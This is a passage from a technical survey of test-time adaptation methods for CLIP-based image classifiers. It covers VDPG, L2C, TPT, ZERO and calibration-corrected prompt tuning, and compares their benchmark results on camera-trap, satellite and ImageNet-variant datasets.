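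Other recent work also combines general and specialised models. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) places small adapters on top of a frozen CLIP. One adapter is trained on source videos and then stays fixed. A copy of it adapts to the new domain, guided by both CLIP and the fixed adapter. The copy starts out identical to the fixed adapter, so at first only CLIP can push it in a new direction, while the fixed adapter limits how far it drifts. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) starts from a model trained without labels and uses distillation to keep the adapted features from overfitting to the target. In *When Small Guides Large* (2025), two networks of different sizes teach each other. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer each improved more this way than when adapted alone.

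For the ecologist's camera, the choice of foundation model matters more than how it is combined with the student. Zero-shot CLIP had a macro F1 of 1.0 out of 100 on iWildCam, so its predictions would be almost worthless as targets there. A teacher for that task would first need training on labelled camera-trap pictures, like the training Meta-DMoE's experts receive.

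## Generating a domain prompt for a frozen vision model

CLIP can also serve as a feature extractor whose weights stay fixed, with a smaller trained network on top. VDPG, from Chi and colleagues' 2024 paper, and its 2025 successor L2C both work this way. They turn about 16 unlabelled pictures from a new camera into a domain prompt, a set of vectors that describes the site, and use it to classify every later picture.

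### Why leave CLIP frozen

Zero-shot CLIP averages 57.1% accuracy on DomainNet, which has images in six styles. After ordinary fine-tuning on five of the styles, it averaged 44.4% on the sixth. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 58.7% on photographs and from 48.2% to 22.5% on infographics, and rose only on quick drawings, from 14.5% to 18.5%. Fine-tuning changes the features of every image, but the training loss measures errors only on the training styles. *Prompt Vision Transformer for Domain Generalization* (Zheng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) reports 47.4% for a fine-tuned network of the same design that was pretrained on ImageNet instead. The two results come from different training set-ups, but they suggest that fine-tuning can remove the whole benefit of CLIP's web-scale training.

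CLIP's zero-shot predictions are close to useless on iWildCam, so the model needs some training there. Chi and colleagues froze the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, and trained a new final layer, which gave a macro F1 of 47.2 at familiar cameras and 38.7 at new ones. Fine-tuning the encoder raised the score at familiar cameras to 48.3 but lowered it at new ones to 36.4.

But how much fine-tuning hurts depends on how it is done. Kamakshidasan and colleagues chose their learning rate on validation cameras, and their fine-tuned ViT-L/14 reached 41.1. FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with its original image-and-caption training objective, reached 41.9 in Chi and colleagues' tests. Averaging FLYP's weights with CLIP's original weights raised this to 46.0, half a point below VDPG, and used no pictures from the new camera.

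The practical case for freezing the model is stronger. Freezing works when a company sells access to a model's features but doesn't release the weights. It also saves memory, because training doesn't backpropagate gradients through the large encoder.

### DoPrompt: one prompt per source domain

Zheng and colleagues' method, DoPrompt, came before VDPG and shows what VDPG changed. It learns a separate prompt $P_d$ for each source domain $d$. The prompt is a few extra vectors that enter a vision transformer alongside the vectors for the patches of the image, so every attention layer can use them. For a picture from a new domain, a small network reads the picture's features and computes weights for blending the source prompts:

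$$P(x)=\sum_d w_d(x)\,P_d,\qquad w_d\ge0,\quad \sum_d w_d=1$$

The picture then goes through the transformer again with this prompt attached. DoPrompt trains the whole transformer as well as the prompts, and adapts to each picture separately instead of once per domain.

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the prompts it averages. If two source prompts stood for brightness levels of 0 and 1, no blend of them could stand for 1.5. One of DoPrompt's training losses rewards the small network for picking the prompt of the picture's own domain, but a picture from a new domain has no such prompt. Meta-DMoE avoids this mismatch between training and use by masking the matching expert. DoPrompt beat the same transformer without prompts by 0.9 points on DomainNet and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on three smaller benchmarks.

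### How VDPG generates a prompt

VDPG has no prompt for any particular source domain. It learns a knowledge bank $B$, a matrix of $Z$ vectors that all the domains share, and a generator that combines the bank with pictures from the new domain. For iWildCam, $Z$ is 100 and each vector has 1,024 numbers. Adapting to a new camera takes three steps:

1. Run the 16 pictures through frozen CLIP. Each picture $x_i$ gives a matrix $E(x_i)$, with one feature vector per row.
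2. Compare every bank vector with every feature vector, and use the resulting weights to average the features of that picture.
3. Average the results over the 16 pictures.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of cross-attention:

$$P_i=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(BW_Q)\,(E(x_i)W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt h}\right)E(x_i)\,W_V,\qquad P=\frac1{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}P_i$$

The $W$ matrices are learned, and $h$ is the length of the projected vectors. Suppose a picture has only two feature vectors, which $W_V$ reduces to the numbers 1 and 5, and their scores against a bank vector are 2 and 0. The softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so this entry of the prompt is about 1.5.

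In the formula, the bank only determines the weights, and the prompt's content comes from the new pictures, although Chi and colleagues describe this as condensing the bank into a prompt. The prompt can therefore represent a site outside the range of the source sites, which DoPrompt's blend cannot. However, the rest of the network may not be able to use such a prompt.

A guidance module combines the prompt with CLIP's output for the picture to be classified, so the prompt doesn't enter CLIP itself. The module attaches a learned class vector to the prompt, then has the prompt attend to the image features and the image features attend to the prompt. A final layer computes the prediction from the class vector. Replacing this two-way attention with ordinary transformer layers, which process the prompt and features as one sequence, lowered macro F1 on iWildCam from 46.4 to 39.7.

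Training uses episodes, with 16 support and 48 query pictures from one source camera. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+0.1\,L_{\text{corr}}+0.1\,L_{\text{dac}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures classification errors on the query pictures. $L_{\text{corr}}$ is the size of the off-diagonal part of $BB^\top$, and lowering it pushes the bank vectors towards being perpendicular, so that they don't duplicate one another. $L_{\text{dac}}$ compares prompts generated from single pictures, including some from other domains. If $d_i$ is the domain of picture $i$ and there are $n$ pictures, it is

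$$L_{\text{dac}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;d_j=d_i}e^{-\|P_i-P_j\|/0.1}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-\|P_i-P_j\|/0.1}}$$

If a picture's prompt is 0.1 away from that of another picture from the same camera and 0.3 away from that of a picture from a different camera, its term in the sum is 0.13. If the distances are swapped, the term is 2.13. The loss is thus low when prompts are similar within a domain and different between domains, whatever animals the pictures show. It requires a record of which camera took each picture, but no class labels. Chi and colleagues used the loss to train the generator on unlabelled camera-trap pictures as well, which raised macro F1 from 45.5 to 46.5.

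At deployment, VDPG adapts in a single forward pass over 16 pictures. This needs no learning rate and minimises no label-free loss, so VDPG can't collapse the way Tent does. An unrepresentative set of pictures can still produce a misleading prompt. Every picture has equal weight in the average, so if some come from a different domain, the prompt describes a mixture. *Feed-Forward Latent Domain Adaptation* (2022), an earlier method that also adapts in a forward pass, uses cross-attention to select the relevant examples.

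### Does the prompt describe the domain?

In an ablation study on iWildCam, Chi and colleagues replaced the generated prompts with other content and measured macro F1 at the new cameras. They also tested models without a prompt, which make better baselines.

| Model | Prompt | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VDPG | generated from the camera's pictures | 46.5 |
| VDPG | zeros | 37.1 |
| VDPG | the knowledge bank itself | 27.9 |
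| VDPG | random values | 24.5 |
| Frozen CLIP and guidance module, ordinary training | none | 39.6 |
| Frozen CLIP and a new final layer | none | 38.7 |

Replacing VDPG's prompt with zeros lowers its score by 9.4 points. This shows that VDPG depends on the prompt, but it overstates the gain from adaptation, because the guidance module received a generated prompt in every training episode and never learned to handle zeros. VDPG scored 6.9 points more than the model trained without a prompt, which scored 39.6, but that gain includes the benefit of the extra losses and the unlabelled data. Without those, VDPG scored 43.6, 4.0 points more than the model without a prompt, and part of that difference may come from sampling the training pictures by camera.

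In a more specific test, they classified pictures from two of the cameras using prompts from other cameras. Scores fell more when the borrowed prompt was less similar to the camera's own. The generated prompts also varied more between cameras than between pictures from the same camera, even when those pictures belonged to different classes. This is decent evidence that the prompts describe sites rather than animals, although two cameras is a small sample.

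If a single picture is enough to produce nearly the right prompt, the picture being classified is enough too. Müller and colleagues' conditions, described earlier, imply that the other pictures then add little to what an ideal classifier could infer from that picture alone. $L_{\text{dac}}$ encourages this redundancy by rewarding the generator for recognising a camera from one picture. VDPG might still help by making the information about the site easier for a real network to use. Chi and colleagues could have tested this by generating a separate prompt from each query picture.

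Episodic training had a larger effect than any part of the architecture. The complete network scored 32.4 with ordinary training and 43.6 with episodic training, both without the additional losses. With ordinary training, adding the generator and the bank to the guidance module lowered the score by more than seven points. Chi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't teach the generator anything about domains. The gap was smaller at familiar cameras, where the network scored 47.0 with ordinary training and 54.5 with episodic training.

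VDPG also needs more than one source domain. With clip art as the target on DomainNet, its accuracy was 55.8% after training on one other style, 71.8% with two and 76.3% with all five. Zero-shot CLIP scored 69.9%, far better than VDPG trained on one style. Even with five source styles, VDPG was slightly worse than zero-shot CLIP on photographs, at 81.5% against 82.3%. With ViT-L/14, VDPG averaged 65.2% over the six styles. That was only 0.8 points above zero-shot CLIP with "a photo of" before the class name, and VDPG was 2.1 points below it on photographs.

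### L2C: learning from the pixels as well

A network that receives only CLIP's features cannot recover anything that CLIP discarded. This loss matters more with a weaker encoder. When Chi and colleagues ran VDPG with the smaller ViT-B/16, its macro F1 on iWildCam fell from 46.5 to 30.1. L2C ("learning to complement") therefore adds a second network that takes the image itself as input.

This side network $S$ is a short stack of transformer layers: three for iWildCam, six for FMoW and one for Camelyon17. It runs in parallel with CLIP's image encoder $I$ and joins it only at the output, so L2C still doesn't need access to CLIP's weights. A step called reverted attention controls what the side network adds:

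$$\tilde I(x)=I(x)+A\cdot S(x),\qquad A=1-\mathrm{softmax}\big(S(x)\cdot I(x)\big)$$

Ordinary attention gives the largest weights to the closest matches. Reverted attention subtracts each weight from 1, so 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and whatever in the side network's output most resembles CLIP's features counts least. This is meant to make the side network use its limited capacity for what CLIP misses. Reverted attention raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 26.9 to 32.9, but the higher score is only indirect evidence that the side network works this way.

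L2C also uses CLIP's text encoder, which VDPG ignores. CLIP's users often average the text vectors from many phrases, such as "a blurry photo of the [class]". Chi and colleagues select phrases that keep the class vectors $T_i$ well apart, as measured by

$$L_{\text{uni}}=\sum_{i\neq j}e^{-2\|T_i-T_j\|^2}$$

Two identical class vectors contribute 1 to this sum, and two at a distance of 1 contribute 0.14. The selection starts with the best single phrase and goes through the others in order, keeping each one that lowers the score of the average. For iWildCam it kept 11 of 80 phrases. The text encoder is then no longer needed. Two learned matrices refine the averaged vectors, one by mixing classes and the other by mixing features:

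$$\tilde T=T+M_c\,T\,M_d$$

Selecting phrases uses no pictures from the new camera. In the complete method, selecting phrases instead of averaging all 80 raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 33.6 to 35.2.

To compute the domain prompt from those pictures, VDPG processes each one separately and averages the results, whereas L2C joins the patches of all the support pictures into one long sequence, so that attention can compare patches from different pictures. An extra learned vector at the start of the sequence collects information about the domain. L2C compares the result with a small table of learned keys and values, ten of each for iWildCam, and uses the similarities to scale the values. The prompt consists of the scaled values and the vector holding the domain information. On FMoW, this gave 40.9% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 37.8% for averaging. On iWildCam, the difference was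 only 0.8 points.

To classify a picture, L2C lets the prompt attend separately to the refined text vectors and to the combined image features. The image features then attend to the version of the prompt that contains text information, and the text vectors attend to the version that contains image information. L2C predicts the class whose adapted text vector is closest to the adapted image vector. It can therefore use a different text vector for "agouti" at each site, whereas zero-shot CLIP uses the same one everywhere.

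### How much of L2C's gain comes from the new domain

Chi and colleagues added the parts of L2C one after another, using ViT-B/16:

| Model | Training on source data | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | none | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| With side network | ordinary | 22.8 | 28.3 |
| With selected and refined text vectors | ordinary | 26.9 | 33.3 |
| With reverted attention | ordinary | 32.9 | 36.1 |
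| With $L_{\text{uni}}$ as a training loss | ordinary | 33.2 | 36.0 |
| With domain prompt and fusion | ordinary | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Same model | episodic | 35.2 | 40.9 |

(The zero-shot score of 9.7 is well above the 1.0 reported for the larger ViT-L/14. The wording of the class names may explain this, since many of the species have both a scientific and an English name.)

On iWildCam, training on the source cameras raised macro F1 from 9.7 to 33.2, and domain adaptation raised it to 35.2. The new camera's images account for at most 2.0 of the 25.5 points gained. On FMoW, the new domain's images account for at most 4.9 of the 26.4 points gained. As with VDPG, adding the prompt without episodic training didn't help.

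These are upper limits because the last step also changes how the model trains. A fairer control would keep the episodes but give every domain the same learned prompt. Reid and colleagues ran this kind of control on DA-MergeLoRA, their method for blending source-specific adapters. They replaced the information from the target images with one trainable vector, so the blend no longer depended on the new domain. Accuracy in the worst region of FMoW fell from 52.3% to 52.0%, and accuracy on Camelyon17 stayed at 96.9%.

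One reason may be that a useful blend for FMoW is nearly the same for every target. With 2016 as the target year, DA-MergeLoRA gave most of the weight to the later source years, and a constant vector can encode that weighting. It is unclear whether the same holds for L2C, but its 4.9-point gain on FMoW could come largely from better training.

On iWildCam, the constant vector lowered DA-MergeLoRA's macro F1 from 33.6 to 19.9. This drop exaggerates the value of the pictures, much as the zeroed prompt did for VDPG, because a single adapter trained on all the source cameras scored 28.9 without adapting. The gain over that sensible alternative is 4.7 points.

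### Comparing across encoders

The published gains of VDPG and L2C over earlier methods combine the effects of two changes, a new way of adapting and a much stronger pretrained encoder. The table separates results by encoder. The fine-tuned models come from Kamakshidasan and colleagues and do not adapt at test time.

| Method | Encoder | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17 (%) | FMoW, worst region (%) | PovertyMap, lower correlation |
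|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABN | convolutional network | 38.3 | 92.4 | 36.6 | 0.56 |
| VDPG | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 30.1 | 93.2 | 37.8 | 0.38 |
| L2C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 35.2 | 94.2 | 40.9 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 35.2 | – | 39.4 | 0.52 |
| VDPG | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.5 | 96.0 | 46.4 | 0.51 |
| L2C | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.6 | 96.1 | 46.7 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.1 | – | – | – |

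With ViT-B/16, both prompt methods score below MABN on iWildCam, even though MABN started from an older kind of network. MABN trained all its weights on camera-trap pictures, and L2C's ablation suggests that such training matters most on iWildCam. Both prompt methods beat MABN on Camelyon17 and FMoW. Their PovertyMap scores cannot be compared with MABN's, because CLIP accepts only three of the satellite images' eight channels.

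L2C and VDPG also have little or no advantage over fine-tuning at this size. On iWildCam, L2C equals a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and VDPG is five points worse. On FMoW, L2C leads by 1.5 points and VDPG trails by 1.6. The argument that fine-tuning ruins CLIP therefore holds on DomainNet, where CLIP already does well, but not on these datasets.

With ViT-L/14 the ranking changes, and on iWildCam VDPG and L2C lead the fine-tuned model by 5.4 and 7.5 points. Moving to the larger encoder adds 16.4 points to VDPG's score and 13.4 to L2C's, compared with 5.9 for fine-tuning. Methods that can't change the encoder depend on its quality, which Chi and colleagues name as VDPG's main limitation. An ecologist who can run only a small model at the camera would do better with MABN.

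### Successors

The closest successors change CLIP's weights instead of adding a prompt to its output. Reid and colleagues argue that prompts treat CLIP as a black box and leave its internal features unchanged. With ViT-B/16, their DA-MergeLoRA averaged 62.4% on DomainNet, compared with 61.2% for L2C. On Camelyon17, it reached 96.9%, compared with 94.2% for L2C, but simply averaging the adapters from the source hospitals reached 95.3% without any target images.

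DA-MergeLoRA's lead over L2C on FMoW is much larger, but an unadapted baseline complicates the comparison. Reid and colleagues' single adapter, trained on all the source data, was 51.0% accurate in the worst region, only 1.3 points below DA-MergeLoRA. Kamakshidasan and colleagues trained a similar adapter for the same encoder and got 39.5%. Training details evidently matter more here than most adaptation methods do, so a method's lead means little unless its baseline was trained the same way.

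Kamakshidasan and colleagues' Proposal2Adapter scores 39.2 on iWildCam with ViT-B/16, the best of these methods, but its 44.9 with ViT-L/14 is below both VDPG and L2C.

They also used its generator to adapt a frozen robot-control model to new tasks, from images of one demonstration. On one group of ten tasks, the success rate was 17.9%, compared with 4.2% for a fixed adapter. On a group of longer tasks, it was only 0.3%. In a larger follow-up, the robot had to put a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy. It succeeded in 46% of attempts, whether the demonstration showed the book going into the back compartment or the left one. With demonstrations from kitchens, it succeeded in 15% of attempts on average. The images seem to have given the model more information about the scene than about the goal, which the robot also received as a written instruction.

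Other recent methods also use a prompt, but search for it at deployment. *FOZO* (2026) adds learnable vectors to the input of a frozen vision transformer and adjusts them on each unlabelled batch. It estimates which changes will lower a loss using only forward passes, without computing a gradient. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) describes several related methods, including DPCore, which keeps a collection of prompts for a stream whose domain keeps changing. These searches don't need a large set of labelled source domains, whereas VDPG's generator learned from 243 cameras for iWildCam. But they bring back the problem that lowering a label-free loss may not improve predictions.

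## Tuning text prompts on a single image

VDPG and L2C can generate a prompt only after training on labelled pictures from many source domains. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduces test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which needs only a pretrained CLIP and the picture to be classified. TPT adjusts the prompt to make CLIP more certain about that picture. It does this separately for every picture, and nothing it learns from one carries over to the next.

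### TPT step by step

CLIP's text encoder receives the phrase "a photo of a [class]" as a series of vectors. TPT treats the four vectors for "a photo of a" as adjustable numbers and leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged. For each picture, it does the following:

1. Make 63 random crops and add the original picture, for a total of 64 views.
2. Compute CLIP's class probabilities for each view.
3. Keep the 10% of views whose predictions have the lowest entropy, which is six views.
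4. Average the probabilities of these six.
5. Take one gradient step on the four vectors to lower the entropy of the average.
6. Classify the original picture with the new prompt, then restore the old one.

The loss is the same as MEMO's, except that TPT discards uncertain views first and updates the prompt instead of the network.

Suppose a camera-trap picture shows a small agouti, there are only two classes, and TPT keeps two views out of three:

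| View | Agouti | Empty | Entropy | Agouti after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Close crop of the animal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Looser crop of the animal | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The two crops have the lowest entropy, and their average prediction has a probability of 0.80 for agouti and an entropy of 0.50. A gradient step that lowers this entropy has to raise the probability of agouti. If it adds 0.3 to the log-odds of agouti in every view, the entropy of the average falls to 0.44. The prediction for the whole picture also changes from "empty" to "agouti", because all the views share one prompt.

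If the looser crop were replaced with one that misses the animal, and CLIP gave "empty" a probability of 0.98, TPT would keep the new crop because CLIP's prediction for it is the most confident of the three. The average probability of "empty" would become 0.54, and the step would reinforce the mistake. CLIP is right about the crop, which shows only grass, but TPT assumes that cropping a picture doesn't change its label. That assumption is weak for any dataset with an "empty" class.

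Shu and colleagues tested TPT on four variants of ImageNet: V2, R, black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies. Average accuracy with CLIP's ViT-B/16 rose from 57.2% to 60.8%. Averaging the text vectors of 80 hand-written phrases reached 59.4% without any adaptation, so better wording alone gives well over half of that gain. With a ResNet-50 encoder, tuning on all the views raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.3%, and discarding the uncertain views raised it to 43.9%.

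### Voting without an update

In the example, the average prediction for the two crops favoured agouti by 80% to 20% before any tuning, so using it as the answer would have corrected the mistake without a gradient step. Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) claim in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that tuning rarely changes the top class of the average, and that the average is more accurate than CLIP's prediction for the original picture.

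Their proof of the first claim assumes that tuning lowers the entropy to zero, so that one class ends up with all the probability. If the class that led at the start loses less probability than it began with, it still has some left, so it must be the class that ends up with all of it. TPT takes only one step and never gets near zero entropy, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it. But the claim holds up well in practice. On ImageNet and the four variants, the top class of the average stayed the same after tuning for 91% to 97% of images. Among the 10% of ImageNet images with the most uncertain averages, it stayed the same for more than 82%.

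The second claim rests on the mathematics of majority votes. If three independent views are each wrong 30% of the time in a two-class problem, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time. Crops of one photograph are far from independent, as Farina and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the claim by combining predictions for different photographs of the same class, which is a much easier case than crops of one photograph.

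ZERO, the method they derive from this argument, makes 64 views, keeps the most confident 30% and lets each cast one vote for its top class. The name refers to a softmax temperature of zero, which turns each set of probabilities into a single vote. Farina and colleagues discard the probabilities because cropping makes CLIP overconfident. They compared ZERO with TPT using ViT-B/16, and these are accuracies in per cent:

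| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | TPT | ZERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Average of ten specialised datasets | 63.6 | 64.8 | 64.2 |
| EuroSAT, one of the ten | 42.0 | 42.9 | 34.3 |

ZERO's lower average on the specialised datasets, which cover subjects such as flowers, cars and textures, comes entirely from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. On the other nine datasets, ZERO averages 67.5% and TPT 67.2%. CLIP is wrong on most images in both EuroSAT and ImageNet-A, but voting helped more on ImageNet-A than anywhere else, so the voting theorem can't explain the EuroSAT failure by CLIP's low accuracy alone. The result depends on whether the confident crops are right more often than the whole picture, which overall accuracy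 doesn't measure.

### What the gradient step adds

In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) changed one stage of the procedure at a time on ImageNet-A. Selecting the confident views raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points, and the way of combining them raised it by 2.1. The gradient step changed accuracy by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

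Part of the reason is that the entropy gradient shrinks as a prediction approaches certainty, as it does in Tent. In the example, the derivative of TPT's loss with respect to the agouti logit is −0.06 for the close crop and −0.15 for the looser one, and a view classified with complete certainty would contribute nothing. The filter therefore keeps the views that influence the update least.

The strength of the evidence also has little effect on the size of the update. TPT resets the optimiser for every picture, and the optimiser's first step moves each number in the prompt by about the same amount whatever the size of the gradient. So an average probability of 51% can move the prompt about as far as one of 99%.

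TPT still beats zero-shot CLIP because it classifies the original image, and the tuning step moves that prediction towards the one the crops favour. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the number of steps from one to twenty raised TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took about fifteen times as long. In their tests, ZERO also scored 56.1% without any steps. This suggests that tuning is a slow way to reach an answer already available from the crops' votes. A single small step does have an advantage where the crops mislead, as on EuroSAT, because it leaves the prediction close to the zero-shot one.

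Improving view selection looks more promising than improving prompt tuning. Sukumar and Thayasiyam examined images where the average prediction across views was wrong but at least one view's prediction was right. These images made up 49% to 73% of all errors. On them, entropy ranked right views above wrong ones no better than chance. Selecting views by entropy classified 20% of these images correctly, compared with 17% for random selection and 84% for a selector given the labels.

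Ranking views partly by how much of the image they cover raised average accuracy on 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%. The method has two settings that were chosen on other images from the same dataset, so someone at a new site would have to guess them. Why it works is unexplained. Favouring larger crops still seems sensible for camera traps, since a larger crop is less likely to miss the animal.

### Calibration after tuning

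A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 70% of the pictures it classifies with 70% confidence. Expected calibration error measures miscalibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Lowering entropy raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right, so tuning is likely to widen this gap. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds that overconfident mistakes then degrade the tuning.

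Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, measured calibration with CLIP's ResNet-50. TPT raised the calibration error from 5.7% to 11.3% on the ten specialised datasets, and from 6.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet and its four variants. Calibration can also worsen without tuning. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) proposes MTA, which tunes nothing and looks for the point where the views' embeddings are densest. Its calibration error on the specialised datasets was 12.2%, slightly worse than TPT's.

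*C-TPT* (2024) starts from the observation that prompts with good calibration spread the classes' text vectors further apart. It measures the spread as the average distance of the text vectors $t_c$ from their centre $\bar t$, and rewards it during tuning:

$$L=L_{\text{TPT}}-\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\|t_c-\bar t\|$$

Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a spread of 0.32. Reducing the similarity to 0.5 raises the spread to 0.5. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, C-TPT had a calibration error of 6.6% on the specialised datasets, close to that of unadapted CLIP, and kept all but 0.4 points of TPT's two-point gain in accuracy. On ImageNet and its variants, the error was still 12.0%, twice that of unadapted CLIP. O-TPT, a later method, penalises similarity between each pair of text vectors. *D-TPT* (2025) regularises the distribution of values within each vector instead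 of the distances between vectors.

Other corrections adjust the probabilities after tuning. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) compares the adapted prediction with the zero-shot one for the same image. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy, the method divides the adapted logits by the smallest temperature that restores the zero-shot entropy. For example, if adaptation changes (0.7, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1), a temperature of 2.6 changes it back to (0.7, 0.3). If adaptation had reversed the prediction to (0.1, 0.9), the result would be (0.3, 0.7). The scaling never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. But it removes all the confidence that adaptation added, even where adaptation has made the model more accurate and some of that confidence is justified. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) also proposes temperature scaling for tuned prompts.

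### Using more than one picture

TPT would not benefit from the ecologist's dozen pictures, because it discards the prompt after each one. Keeping the prompt is risky. When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting it, TPT worked well for the first 500 images, but accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 and ended at around 3%. A dozen updates might do no harm, but this experiment doesn't show that they would help on later pictures. Several methods carry information from one picture to the next in other ways.

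*Visual Prompt Tuning for Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduces DePT, which puts the prompt in the image encoder. DePT adds learned vectors to a vision transformer and trains them together with the whole network on labelled source data, so it cannot start from an unmodified CLIP. On the new domain, it updates only these vectors and the final layer. It trains on each image using the class with the highest average predicted probability among the image's nearest neighbours in a memory of recent images from that domain. A self-supervised loss also makes the features of two altered copies of an image more similar.

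On VisDA-C, which tests adaptation from computer-generated images to photographs, DePT reached 88.0% accuracy with 1% of the target data, 7.1 points higher than an earlier method that updates the whole network. But 1% of VisDA-C's roughly 55,000 target images is still about 550, or about 46 for each of its 12 classes. With only a dozen pictures from iWildCam, the nearest neighbour of a picture would often be a different species.

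A cache avoids gradient steps. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) describes TDA, which stores features of past test images in a positive and a negative cache and combines their similarity scores with CLIP's own. The positive cache holds confident examples for each predicted class. If CLIP labels one image "agouti" with high confidence, a later image with similar features gets a higher score for agouti. The negative cache lowers the scores of classes that CLIP is likely to confuse.

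TDA can start with a single picture, but it doesn't help with species missing from the first dozen, and it may mislabel pictures of them as a species already in the cache. A confident mistake also stays in the cache and makes similar pictures more likely to get the same wrong label. When Sheng and colleagues mixed adversarial images into the stream, TDA's accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 33.3% to 23.1%, the same as unadapted CLIP.

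*CLIPTTA* (2025) returns to gradient steps, but replaces TPT's entropy loss with a contrastive loss close to the one that trained CLIP to match each picture in a batch with its own caption. Test pictures have no captions, so CLIPTTA uses the predicted classes instead. The loss compares pictures with one another, so it needs a batch, preferably with several classes. Twelve pictures that CLIP labels "empty" would all have the same caption, so the loss would have no differing captions to contrast.

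CLIPTTA raised average accuracy on ImageNet and its four variants from 59.4% to 63.4%. ZERO, which uses one image at a time, averaged 63.7% on the same five datasets in its own tests. CLIPTTA's advantage is clearer on specialised data such as EuroSAT, where it beat an earlier batch method by 22.3 points.

These methods that use several pictures all work best when the pictures come from one domain. *Ramen* (2026) does not assume a single domain. For each test picture, it retrieves similar ones from the stream and adapts on those. On a mixture of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-100-C, 40.9% of the retrieved pictures had the same corruption as the test picture, compared with 6.7% for random selection. The rest had a different corruption, though some corruptions, such as the various kinds of noise, are nearly alike.

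Retrieval requires a longer stream, because the stream has to contain enough suitable pictures. With 15 equally common domains, collecting 16 pictures from one of them takes about 240 inputs on average. An ecologist wouldn't need retrieval, since the files record which camera took each picture. Retrieval would be more useful to a website that receives photographs from unknown sources.

### How the methods compare

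Huang and colleagues ran more than 20 methods in one codebase with CLIP's ViT-B/16. Natural shifts are the four ImageNet variants, the specialised datasets are the same ten as before, and corruptions are those of ImageNet-C. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | What changes at test time | Natural shifts | Specialised datasets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
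| TPT | text prompt | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| C-TPT | text prompt | 55.6 | 62.7 | 24.8 |
| TPS | text vector of each class | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| ZERO | nothing; crops vote | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
| TDA | cache of past pictures | 58.5 | 66.5 | 27.9 |
| OnZeta | running record of past predictions | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| DeYO | normalisation layers | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

TPS shows that shifting the text encoder's output class vectors directly works better than tuning the text prompt. It avoids backpropagating through the text encoder and gains twice as much as TPT on natural shifts. On corruptions, DeYO's filtered entropy minimisation does far better than every prompt method, while ZERO does worse than no adaptation, probably because every crop of a noisy image is just as noisy.

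C-TPT is worse than zero-shot CLIP in all three columns, although it was better in Sheng and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50. These methods' gains are evidently small enough to depend on the encoder and the implementation.

Methods that cache earlier images do best on the specialised datasets. Their scores come from whole test sets, usually thousands of images in random order, so they don't show how well a cache works after a dozen images. When Huang and colleagues grouped images of the same class together, as in a burst from a camera, most of these methods scored close to zero-shot CLIP and got worse as the grouping became stronger.

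A better pretrained model can make adaptation unnecessary. SigLIP has the same structure as CLIP but a different training loss. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, SigLIP without adaptation scored 73.9% on the specialised datasets, more than any method in the table achieved on CLIP with an encoder of the same size. Of the seven single-image methods they tried on SigLIP, only TPT improved on this, by 0.2 points, and ZERO lowered it to 71.4%. But on ImageNet-A, ZERO raised SigLIP's accuracy from 45.1% to 61.8%. On a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images, all but one of the single-image methods tested lowered accuracy.

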